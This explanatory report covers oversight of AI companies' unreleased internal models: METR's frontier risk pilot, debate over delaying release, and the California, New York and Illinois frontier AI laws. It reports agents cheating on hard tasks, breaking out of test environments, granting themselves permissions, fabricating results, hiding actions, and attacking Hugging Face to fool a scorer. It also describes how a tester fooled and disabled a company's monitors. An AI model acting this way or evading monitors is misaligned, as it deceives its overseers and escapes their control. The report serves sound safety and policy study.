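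The release pause is aimed at misuse by customers and does little about what a model might do inside Anthropic. The 14-day wait addresses that, but only for one kind of work. After two weeks, the company's researchers could be using a model that the public might not see for months.

### The argument against delaying release

Five months earlier, someone at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, had argued that a gap like this makes the world less safe. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* appeared in about late June, when Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public for four months. The author recommended that companies delay public release only if they also slow development and internal use, but called this view tentative.

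The argument starts from the use of AI to do AI research. A model working inside a company helps build a stronger one, and its aims, or those of the few people directing it, shape its successor's aims. If those aims are bad, the company makes the decisive mistake when it hands its research to the first model. Checking the successor before launch is too late, because by then it may be able to appear safe, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape from the company. Competition would also push the company to launch such a useful model.

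In the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*, an internal model finishes automating AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. By December, company and government leaders defer to that successor. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, long after refusing a product launch could have prevented it.

The author argues that delay also lets AI abilities advance faster than society's understanding of them and leaves very few people in control of the strongest systems. In the author's view, it also denies outside researchers better models to study, and everyone else tools that might help them understand events and coordinate a response. The author would even have companies publicly release models that are close to automating AI research before using them for that research at all.

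How much weight this argument deserves depends on how near such automation is. It has become less speculative since June, because OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level. The scenario still illustrates a danger without evidence of how likely it is. One commenter under the post used the same reasoning to argue that if the danger lies in internal use, companies should delay internal use, and that rushing models out to the public is a roundabout remedy.

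### Misuse, partner access and testing without release

Misuse is the obvious objection to early release, and the author concedes that delay probably reduces it in the short term. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because early release shows people what the risks are and lets many more defenders prepare. A company could consistently hold models back to give defenders a lasting lead, but this would be expensive, and society would be unprepared for any sudden jump in what the public can use.

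In June the author thought the risk of catastrophe from misuse of models like Mythos Preview was quite low. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra and the Zero Energy results have since strengthened the objection, at least for hacking. But the testers had switched off the public product's safeguards, so neither shows what a criminal could do with it. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also cautioned against reading Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Anthropic, which knows more about its filters than any outsider, evidently doesn't trust them enough to rely on them for its next models.

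The author thought the most serious drawback of release might be that rival developers can use a released model for their own research or train their models on its answers. This speeds up the whole field and leaves the leader less room to be cautious. Companies can try to block such uses, but outsiders can't easily see how well that works.

Giving selected partners access is a possible middle course between keeping a model in-house and releasing it. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, suggested treating the time between a model's first internal use and its release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security companies use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers get it. Project Glasswing later followed much the same plan. A buffer works well against hacking because repaired flaws stay repaired, but it does little about a model that is changing the course of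 AI research inside its developer. AI Futures Notes also argues that access for a few partners misses most of the benefits of a public release. Voters and most researchers still don't learn what the model can do.

OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general sale and restricted only the most dangerous features. This seems a better compromise than the one some of Mills's sources favoured, which would allow access only through specialised products. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that researchers warned of risks even from internal testing and use, which neither approach removes.

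Outside testing can provide much of the needed scrutiny without a public release. UK AISI found GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks before the public had the model, using a version without filters that ordinary customers could not get. The same test would have worked on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell. Public users see a model with the product's safeguards in place, and OpenAI's figures from the Hugging Face episode suggest that it can behave very differently without them. A few testers with deep access are probably more useful than many customers for judging what a model might do inside a company.

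Testers are weaker at finding faults that nobody has thought of. UK AISI said that information from past incidents was valuable in assessing models, but that spotting failures which had not occurred in earlier models remained an urgent and unsolved problem. When a model has many users, they sometimes find such failures by accident, as ChatGPT's users did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. The public also learns nothing from private testing unless somebody publishes the results. Even for GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI's findings did not appear until 25 days after the launch.

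Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra for the sake of scrutiny would not have been worth the risk, because it would have given customers an agent that OpenAI knew exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. OpenAI could have met most of the need for scrutiny without exposing customers to the model by publishing the model's scores on the tests it had already used for GPT-6 Astra and letting UK AISI repeat its own tests.

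## METR's assessment of internal models at four companies

A few months before it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, METR tried a kind of assessment that doesn't depend on a model launch or an incident. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, whether or not the companies would ever release the underlying models.

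METR describes the exercise as entity-based, meaning that it examines a whole company and its use of AI, on a schedule that isn't tied to any product. Testing one model at a time would miss some of the risk, because the same model is more dangerous in a company that gives it broad permissions and seldom checks its work. METR had earlier asked companies to disclose how they manage internal models, and in the pilot it collected some of that information itself.

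### How the pilot worked

METR's assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and its conclusions apply to the models and practices of that month. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Developers often show customers only a summary of the chain of thought, which may leave out a model's reasoning about whether to break a rule.

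The companies also gave METR non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR combined this with system cards, other published research, and its own tests of internal and public models.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft to give them notice, and it made small corrections and added some information in response to their comments. No company had the right to veto the public report, although under earlier agreements METR had needed companies' approval before publishing certain evaluations.

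One important piece of evidence came from a separate project, in which METR tested Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents from inside the company. An Anthropic staff member had arranged the test. David Rein of METR spent three weeks there playing an evil Claude, as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, dates the first public account to 26 March. The May report added findings that METR had not discussed before.

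### Rogue deployments

METR wanted to know whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. An agent might, for example, use computing power meant for its task to run more agents that nobody asked for.

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions an agent is able to take, motive is whether it might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards. A rogue deployment needs all three, so a company can lower the risk by reducing any one of them. For example, it can train a model to behave better or monitor it more closely without making it less capable.

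METR concluded that the agents from February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. In a passage quoted by Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026), METR explains that this means the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

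Both of those tests depend on the company already being suspicious, which is a large assumption given the warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack.

Some coverage went further than METR did. 80,000 Hours dropped the word "plausibly" and described models pursuing their own goals. METR's evidence on motive supports the narrower claim that agents break rules to finish the tasks people give them, or to appear to have finished.

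### What the agents could do

METR used four of its own benchmarks, two from other organisations and eight open-ended challenges. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight.

Agents did best on work where they could easily check their progress, such as rewriting a program, looking for security flaws or making code run faster. They completed projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks. The most capable models finished almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours.

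These models were becoming too capable for the tests to measure well. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that in March METR also tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. Only five of the 228 tasks were of that length, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR has not said whether this was one of the models in the pilot.

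The agents were much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. Rein collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for subverting Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. In another test that 80,000 Hours describes, Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs.

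An agent trying to expand a rogue deployment would get little useful feedback before a mistake exposed it, so poor strategic judgement was an obstacle. The evidence for that weakness is fairly limited, though, because Rein's test had only 32 items and covered one company's models and monitoring. The companies also want to fix the weakness, because customers would pay a great deal for an agent that plans well.

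### What the agents did on hard tasks

METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents broke out of test environments, gave themselves extra permissions, invented results and hid what they had done. METR rated the incidents on one scale for how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user wanted and another for what it did to avoid detection.

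Cheating rose sharply as tasks got harder. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts. In a milder case, METR told the same model to use an older AI system, GPT-3.5, for part of a task, but the account it was given had run out of credit. Although Opus 4.6 acknowledged that the instructions called for GPT-3.5, it reasoned that the scorer would look only at the results and used a free model it found online.

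80,000 Hours thinks that shortages like this one are the most likely reason for a model to start a rogue deployment in 2026. Agents usually work with a fixed allowance of computing power, and an agent that quietly obtains more has a better chance of finishing its task. Training can make the problem worse, because a model that cheats without being caught by the company's checks earns the same reward as for a real solution and becomes more likely to cheat again.

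METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. This is less reassuring after July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to try to fool an automatic scorer. Whether that counts as a rogue deployment is debatable, since OpenAI's staff had started the agents. But METR had described this motive in May, and it was enough to cause serious harm to another company.

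The incidents do not show how common such behaviour is, since that would require knowing how many sessions ended without one. METR gathered them from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests, and it relied on the companies to notice and report the private ones. It placed little weight on standard tests of a model's inclinations or on staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. It preferred real incidents, which are harder to dismiss as artificial.

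### Whether they would be caught

The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. Rein disabled or fooled some of Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, and Anthropic has been fixing the weaknesses he found.

Rein had a great advantage over an AI model because Anthropic's monitors can read a model's chain of thought but could not read his notes. If they had been able to, they would have caught him almost immediately. He thought the monitoring might well miss any single rogue action by a badly misaligned model. But the model would have to take many such actions to achieve anything important, and he expected Anthropic to catch it within days or, at most, weeks.

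This protection depends on models doing their difficult thinking in text that people and monitors can read. METR concluded from information about the models' design that none of the companies' best models could do a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. It also tested models on four benchmarks with the written reasoning turned off, and ran experiments on how misleading that reasoning can be. The companies said they had not deliberately trained their models to make the reasoning look legible, and METR counted those statements as evidence.

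The point about design is the strongest of these, because the design limits what a model can do whatever its aims are. But a model might still learn to write misleading reasoning, and this is more of a worry because OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra had greater control over its reasoning.

### What internal access added

METR's evidence on the three questions came from both public and private sources:

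| | Available to outsiders | Supplied by the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Released models and published benchmark results | The most capable internal models and information on how staff used agents |
| Motive | System cards and cheating by released models in METR's tests | Raw reasoning and privately reported incidents |
| Opportunity | METR's March account of its work at Anthropic | Information about monitoring, model design and training |

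METR's access probably added least to what was known about agents' motives. Opus 4.6 was already on sale when METR published its 80% figure. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5.5, another released model, that the model lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% and 10% for the two models before it. A careful reader of system cards could already have worked out that agents often cheat when a task is too hard for them.

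Companies usually reported much lower rates than METR did, because high rates appear only on very difficult or impossible tasks. METR's main contribution on this question was therefore a harder test, which it could have run on a public model.

Access mattered much more for assessing opportunity, which outsiders can't judge by using a product. System cards mostly describe the model, and a company with a well-behaved model might still have careless internal security.

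Access to internal models also helped METR assess means, because tests of public models alone could not have ruled out a stronger in-house model capable of sustaining a large rogue deployment. By testing the strongest internal models, METR could put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. That limit holds only if each company provided its best model, and only until the company trains a better one.

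### How independent the pilot was

METR said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could leave for any reason until it approved non-public information for the report, and METR would not announce that it had left. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have avoided publicity by leaving. The four named companies all stayed, but readers cannot tell whether another one started and withdrew. The option to leave also gave the companies some leverage over METR early on, though this weakened once they had approved their information and could no longer stop publication.

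Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR flagged these changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. It says it left out nothing else important to those conclusions. But a number of interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without notice, so readers can't tell how much of METR's evidence for those claims is missing.

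Ajeya Cotra, who led the report with Hjalmar Wijk, later argued for a stricter rule in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra accepts that outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but says they should be able to read the evidence and decide difficult scientific questions for themselves, without having to trust the evaluators' judgement. Publishing evidence also lets companies learn from one another's safety work and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. The pilot fell short of this standard where METR removed supporting evidence without saying so.

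METR admits that it set a relatively high bar for resisting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Leaving out claims one cannot defend is ordinary care, but it becomes a problem if an evaluator demands stronger proof for unflattering claims than for favorable ones.

METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, which limits the report's practical use. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president told a subcommittee in September that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had been doing. A legislator with such facts would probably want to know which company had the weakest monitoring, and METR may have learned enough in the pilot to give at least a rough answer.

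METR says it made these choices mainly because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. The exercise was voluntary, it had no established template, and staff at each company put substantial work into it. In return for accepting these terms, METR got more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in its previous evaluations. The option to withdraw silently presumably made it easier for a company to agree before knowing what METR would find.

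A commenter on METR's summary objected that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This was probably true of the pilot, though OpenAI asked METR for help after the July break-in, when an outside investigation was useful to the company too. METR takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, which gives it some protection against financial pressure. But it relies on extensive free access to the developers' models, and it can assess an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

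The terms were reasonable for a first attempt, and there might have been no report without them, but they would also have suited a company with something to hide. METR stands by its conclusions but wants later assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### Companies that did not take part

METR's list of companies with published frontier safety policies also includes Amazon, Microsoft, xAI and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, but none of them was a named participant in the pilot. xAI has given METR access to models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR also names Amazon as a partner in piloting frontier risk assessments, but does not say whether that work was connected to this pilot.

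No Chinese developer took part either. METR was able to test models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement because anyone can download those models, but it can't do this with a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Companies that volunteer may also be more careful than those that don't, so the results from these four are a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

### The planned repeat

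In May METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so the first results, already nine weeks old at publication, would soon be out of date.

METR had not published a second Frontier Risk Report by 5 December. It may have begun a new round without announcing it, but the public had no newer assessment covering several companies.

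Hiring is probably a bigger obstacle for METR than money. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it had been struggling to hire enough researchers. METR also did a good deal of other work in the autumn, including an examination of OpenAI's internal monitoring with Redwood Research, published in October. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had three weeks of deep access and found gaps, and that OpenAI extended the system's coverage.

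METR also spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at a single company, Anthropic. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's version of a general capability index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

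This finding depended on unreleased models. Besides Model 2, METR learned of a Model 3 and a Model 4, which finished training between August and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the internal models' scores rule out the view that Mythos Preview was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at its old pace. From public models alone, one could still argue for that view. He also notes that the result surprised many people, including METR's team. Outsiders had some warning, though, because Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its Opus 5.5 system card about six weeks earlier.

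The terms differed from those of the pilot. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR used that right to report that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A few weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of its August report. That review was done under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions.

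The open redactions in the November assessment let readers know that a great deal was missing, while readers of the May report could not judge how much supporting detail METR had removed. Open redactions are better, but outsiders still cannot check the most important reasoning. According to thezvi, the redacted passages included METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration, which readers need to judge whether it will continue.

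In a comment that thezvi quotes, Cotra read the November findings as showing that Anthropic had probably already crossed its scaling policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. If Cotra is right, Anthropic's next risk report may require an outside review.

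## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

METR could assess internal models at four companies only because those companies agreed. Three American states now require some reporting about such models. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers brought it closer to California's law before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

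### Duties that cover internal use

The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the California law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition covers a developer's storage and use of a model as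 well as its deployment.

A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

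The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this as a duty to explain, before extensive internal use, why the company believes its safeguards are adequate. The law's wording is weaker and requires a description of the company's general approach, which a company can give without publishing anything about a particular model.

The table sets out the main provisions. The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois section numbers come from the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the signed law may differ in detail.

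| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Framework covers risks from internal use | § 22757.12(a)(10) | § 1421(1)(j) | § 10(a)(10) |
| Review before extensive internal use | § 22757.12(a)(4) | § 1421(1)(d) | § 10(a)(4) |
| Confidential summary of internal-use risk, normally every three months | § 22757.12(d) | § 1422(2) | § 10(e) |
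| Public transparency report, only on deployment to third parties | § 22757.12(c) | § 1421(3) | § 10(c) |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, § 22757.13(c) | 72 hours, § 1422(3) | 72 hours, § 15(c) |
| Developers register with the state | No | Yes, § 1428 | Yes, § 18 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, § 10(d) |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

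Companies must publish information about a particular model only when they deploy it, which all three laws define as making it available to a third party. They must then publish a transparency report. A large developer's report must include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A model that only employees use never needs a transparency report, however capable it is.

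Under SB 53, a restricted release counts as deployment because approved customers are third parties, unless they have the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. This is clearer than Anthropic's scaling policy, which left room for dispute over whether giving Mythos Preview to partners was a "public" deployment. Whether the system card was late under SB 53 would depend on whether the partners' early work was mainly evaluation, and Anthropic has said too little about that work for anyone else to judge.

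### Who reads the summaries

For a model that stays in-house, the state relies mainly on the quarterly summaries. A California developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while a New York developer will need the regulator's agreement. California developers submit the summaries through a confidential portal, described in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

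In July 2026, one AI Science Advisor at Cal OES was responsible for reviewing these summaries, according to Transformer. SB 53 sets no minimum content for them. It requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that does little assessment can submit a brief summary, as long as it still follows its own framework.

California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to send a summary, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, so Transformer slightly overstates its case when it calls this oversight strictly voluntary. Transformer's reasons are that the adviser can do little more than alert the Attorney General and that even the governor cannot order a company to act. SB 53 also gives the state no power to stop a company from using a dangerous model, and the maximum fine of $1 million is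 at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

The public sees none of the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymised information on critical safety incidents, but the report need not cover the summaries. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been made public. New York's regulator, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, may do more because it can write detailed rules, possibly including what a summary must contain.

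An earlier, stricter version of California's bill, from July 2025, required a large developer to post on its website any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By September, lawmakers had replaced this requirement with the confidential summaries, removed independent audits planned from 2030, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lawmakers made these changes to address opponents' concerns.

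### Three gaps

The three gaps that Kwon and Casper identify, introduced at the start, all appear in the state laws. Their paper predates Illinois's law, SB 315, but that law copies most of the provisions they criticise.

The scope of the laws is unclear because none of them defines "extensive" internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that whether use is extensive could depend on how long or how much staff use a model, how closely they connect it to other systems, or how far they rely on its output. Almost any definition would have covered the wide use of Mythos Preview that Anthropic allowed after a one-day review. OpenAI's practice of starting with a few users is harder to classify, because a small team could rely on a model for a company's most important research while the company described its use as limited.

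New York's law also applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It covers a product with customers in New York, but might not cover a model that only engineers in San Francisco use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have effectively created a national standard, because developers will deploy and operate their models in all three states. That argument is more convincing for products than for models that are never released.

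A well-funded developer that kept all its models in-house might never reach the revenue threshold of $500 million a year. California would then not require a framework or quarterly summaries from it, though it would still have to report critical safety incidents. Trade groups opposing SB 53 made the related argument that small developers, such as China's DeepSeek, can build models as risky as those of larger companies.

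Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duties on how a company uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This would target the right models, but regulators would have to trust the company's description of that use. It would be easier to verify a rule that applied the duties once the total computing power used to run a model passed a set threshold, but that rule would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

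Fixed reporting dates are a poor fit for internal models, which companies can change at any time. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January. Throughout February, staff fine-tune it daily, connect it to new tools and change how they work with it. Training on the company's own code, for instance, could make the model much better at navigating internal systems. If each day's changes improved it by only 0.5% at some task, it would be about 35% better after 60 days. By March, the January assessment may no longer describe the model, but the company can still judge that no single change was large enough to matter.

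The wording of SB 53 widens this gap more than the example suggests. A framework must explain how the company decides that a model has changed enough to require new disclosures, but those disclosures are the transparency reports that accompany deployment. A company could admit that an in-house model had changed substantially without having to make any new public disclosure. The next quarterly summary might mention the change if the company had reassessed the model, but it would not have to include the test results.

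Three months is longer than both the 42 days before Anthropic published anything about Mythos Preview and the 60 days between the first messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another and their break-in at Hugging Face. A developer could therefore comply fully with a quarterly schedule and report on either episode only after it was over.

Kwon and Casper would add assessments whenever a model shows a particular dangerous ability or a company puts it to a new high-stakes use. They also suggest keeping continuous records of changes that regulators could inspect. Both ideas would raise companies' costs, and inspectors would need enough technical knowledge to understand the records.

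Regulators still can't see which internal models exist. California does not require developers to register. New York will require a large developer to file a disclosure statement listing its owners and contact details, and to renew it at least every two years. The state will then know which companies to watch, but not what models they have. Neither state has an independent way to check a company's summary against its records.

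This leaves regulators with a circular problem, because they often can't demand information about a model until they know the law covers it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicine, where companies must submit detailed trial plans before testing a drug on people.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in may not have counted

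Developers must also report critical safety incidents, including those that involve internal use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These rules matter for unreleased models because an incident may be the first sign that one exists. But the Hugging Face break-in seemingly did not qualify under any of the three laws, according to a post by Mackenzie Arnold quoted in Transformer.

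Under the definition, stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and nobody did. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but nothing suggests that the damage came close to $1 billion. The only remaining provision covers a model that deceives its developer to get past controls or monitoring. The behaviour must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

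California could make a reasonable case under that provision, because OpenAI's agents got past the company's controls in a test meant to measure hacking, not escape. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not the company, or that the episode did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. A company deciding in private whether to report such an episode would find it easy to conclude that it didn't have to.

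The July 2025 version of SB 53 would probably have covered the break-in. It included any loss of control that damaged property, and its provision on deception did not require an increase in catastrophic risk. It also covered unauthorised access to a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. Under the law as enacted, a company would have no duty to tell California that a foreign government had stolen the weights of its best unreleased model, unless the theft led to death, injury or a catastrophe.

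A report to the state would not have sped up disclosure much in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI announced its role the day after its staff made the connection. The deadlines would have mattered more for the Australian health portal, if the laws had covered that incident. OpenAI took 30 days to tell the Australian government, which is twice California's limit and ten times New York's. Still, a narrow definition of reportable incidents has a practical advantage, because a broad one could overwhelm a single reviewer with minor reports.

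### The case for secrecy and light duties

A detailed account of an unreleased model's weaknesses would help thieves and competitors. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups warned that Cal OES would have to protect the summaries from criminals and foreign adversaries, and that without strong safeguards the law could make people less safe. Kwon and Casper, who want closer oversight, accept that forced disclosure could expose trade secrets through leaks or transparency laws. A company may also be more candid with a regulator than in a document its critics will read.

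These are good reasons to withhold details, but not to withhold everything. The July 2025 bill already let companies remove trade secrets and security information from the assessments they published, as long as they described what they had removed and why. Regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines also handle confidential information and can still verify what companies tell them.

The trade groups also thought that quarterly reports were unnecessary and that 15 days might be too short to establish the facts of an incident. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

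A better argument for starting with light duties is that reporting requirements can supply evidence about what AI systems can do before a state decides whether to go further. In 2024, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited companies from releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought that rules should rest on such evidence. But lawmakers and researchers can learn little from summaries that hardly anyone is allowed to read.

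In a letter quoted in the committee's second analysis, Anthropic supported SB 53 because it would turn voluntary practices into legal duties. The company argued that without such a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The legal duty is a benefit because a company now risks a penalty if it ignores its published framework, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

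### Illinois's audits

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy influence from industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

The company chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. The company must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Under the text the Illinois Senate passed, the fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor can see all material reasonably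 necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company can require the auditor to read it on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

The audit checks whether the company follows its own plan, not whether the plan is good. Suppose a company promises in its plan to hold a one-day review before staff widely use a new model. It would pass this part of the audit if it held the review, even if one day was far too short to find the model's faults. A cautious company with an ambitious plan could do worse in an audit than a careless one with a vague plan.

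A compliance audit could still find important problems. In the Senate's text, the audit covers the quarterly summaries and the ban on false statements as well as the framework. An auditor could therefore check what a company told the state about an internal model against the company's own records, which nobody in California or New York is required to do. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. That assessment might expose failures like the missed warning at OpenAI in May.

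Companies can redact the published report, and the copy they send to the state has redactions too. The Senate's text requires them to keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. It is unclear how this applies to a model that a company never deploys. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, so a member of the public who doubted an audit could not sue the company under it.

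### Employees who report risks

Until the audits begin, an employee may be the only person able to tell a regulator that a summary is misleading. SB 53 protects some employees who do this, under sections 1107 to 1107.2 of California's Labor Code. A developer may not punish them for informing the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. A company violates SB 53 if it breaks its own framework, so an employee could report that it had skipped a promised review of an internal model without proving that the model was dangerous.

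An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The employee must show that their report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

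SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those responsibilities who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking but not of dangers that are legal. SB 53 does not protect contractors, including outside testers and auditors.

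The law doesn't protect conversations with journalists either, so it would not have covered the insiders who described unreleased models to Mills. It is also unclear whether a congressional committee is a "federal authority", although members of Congress have asked to hear from such employees. The trade groups thought existing law was sufficient and the new terms too subjective, because researchers often disagree about what is risky. More basically, Kwon and Casper note that even a protected employee has to recognise the problem, understand that the law covers it and accept the risk to their career.

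New York's final act contains no whistleblower protections, and those in Illinois take effect in January 2027. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. Congress does not appear to have passed it. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

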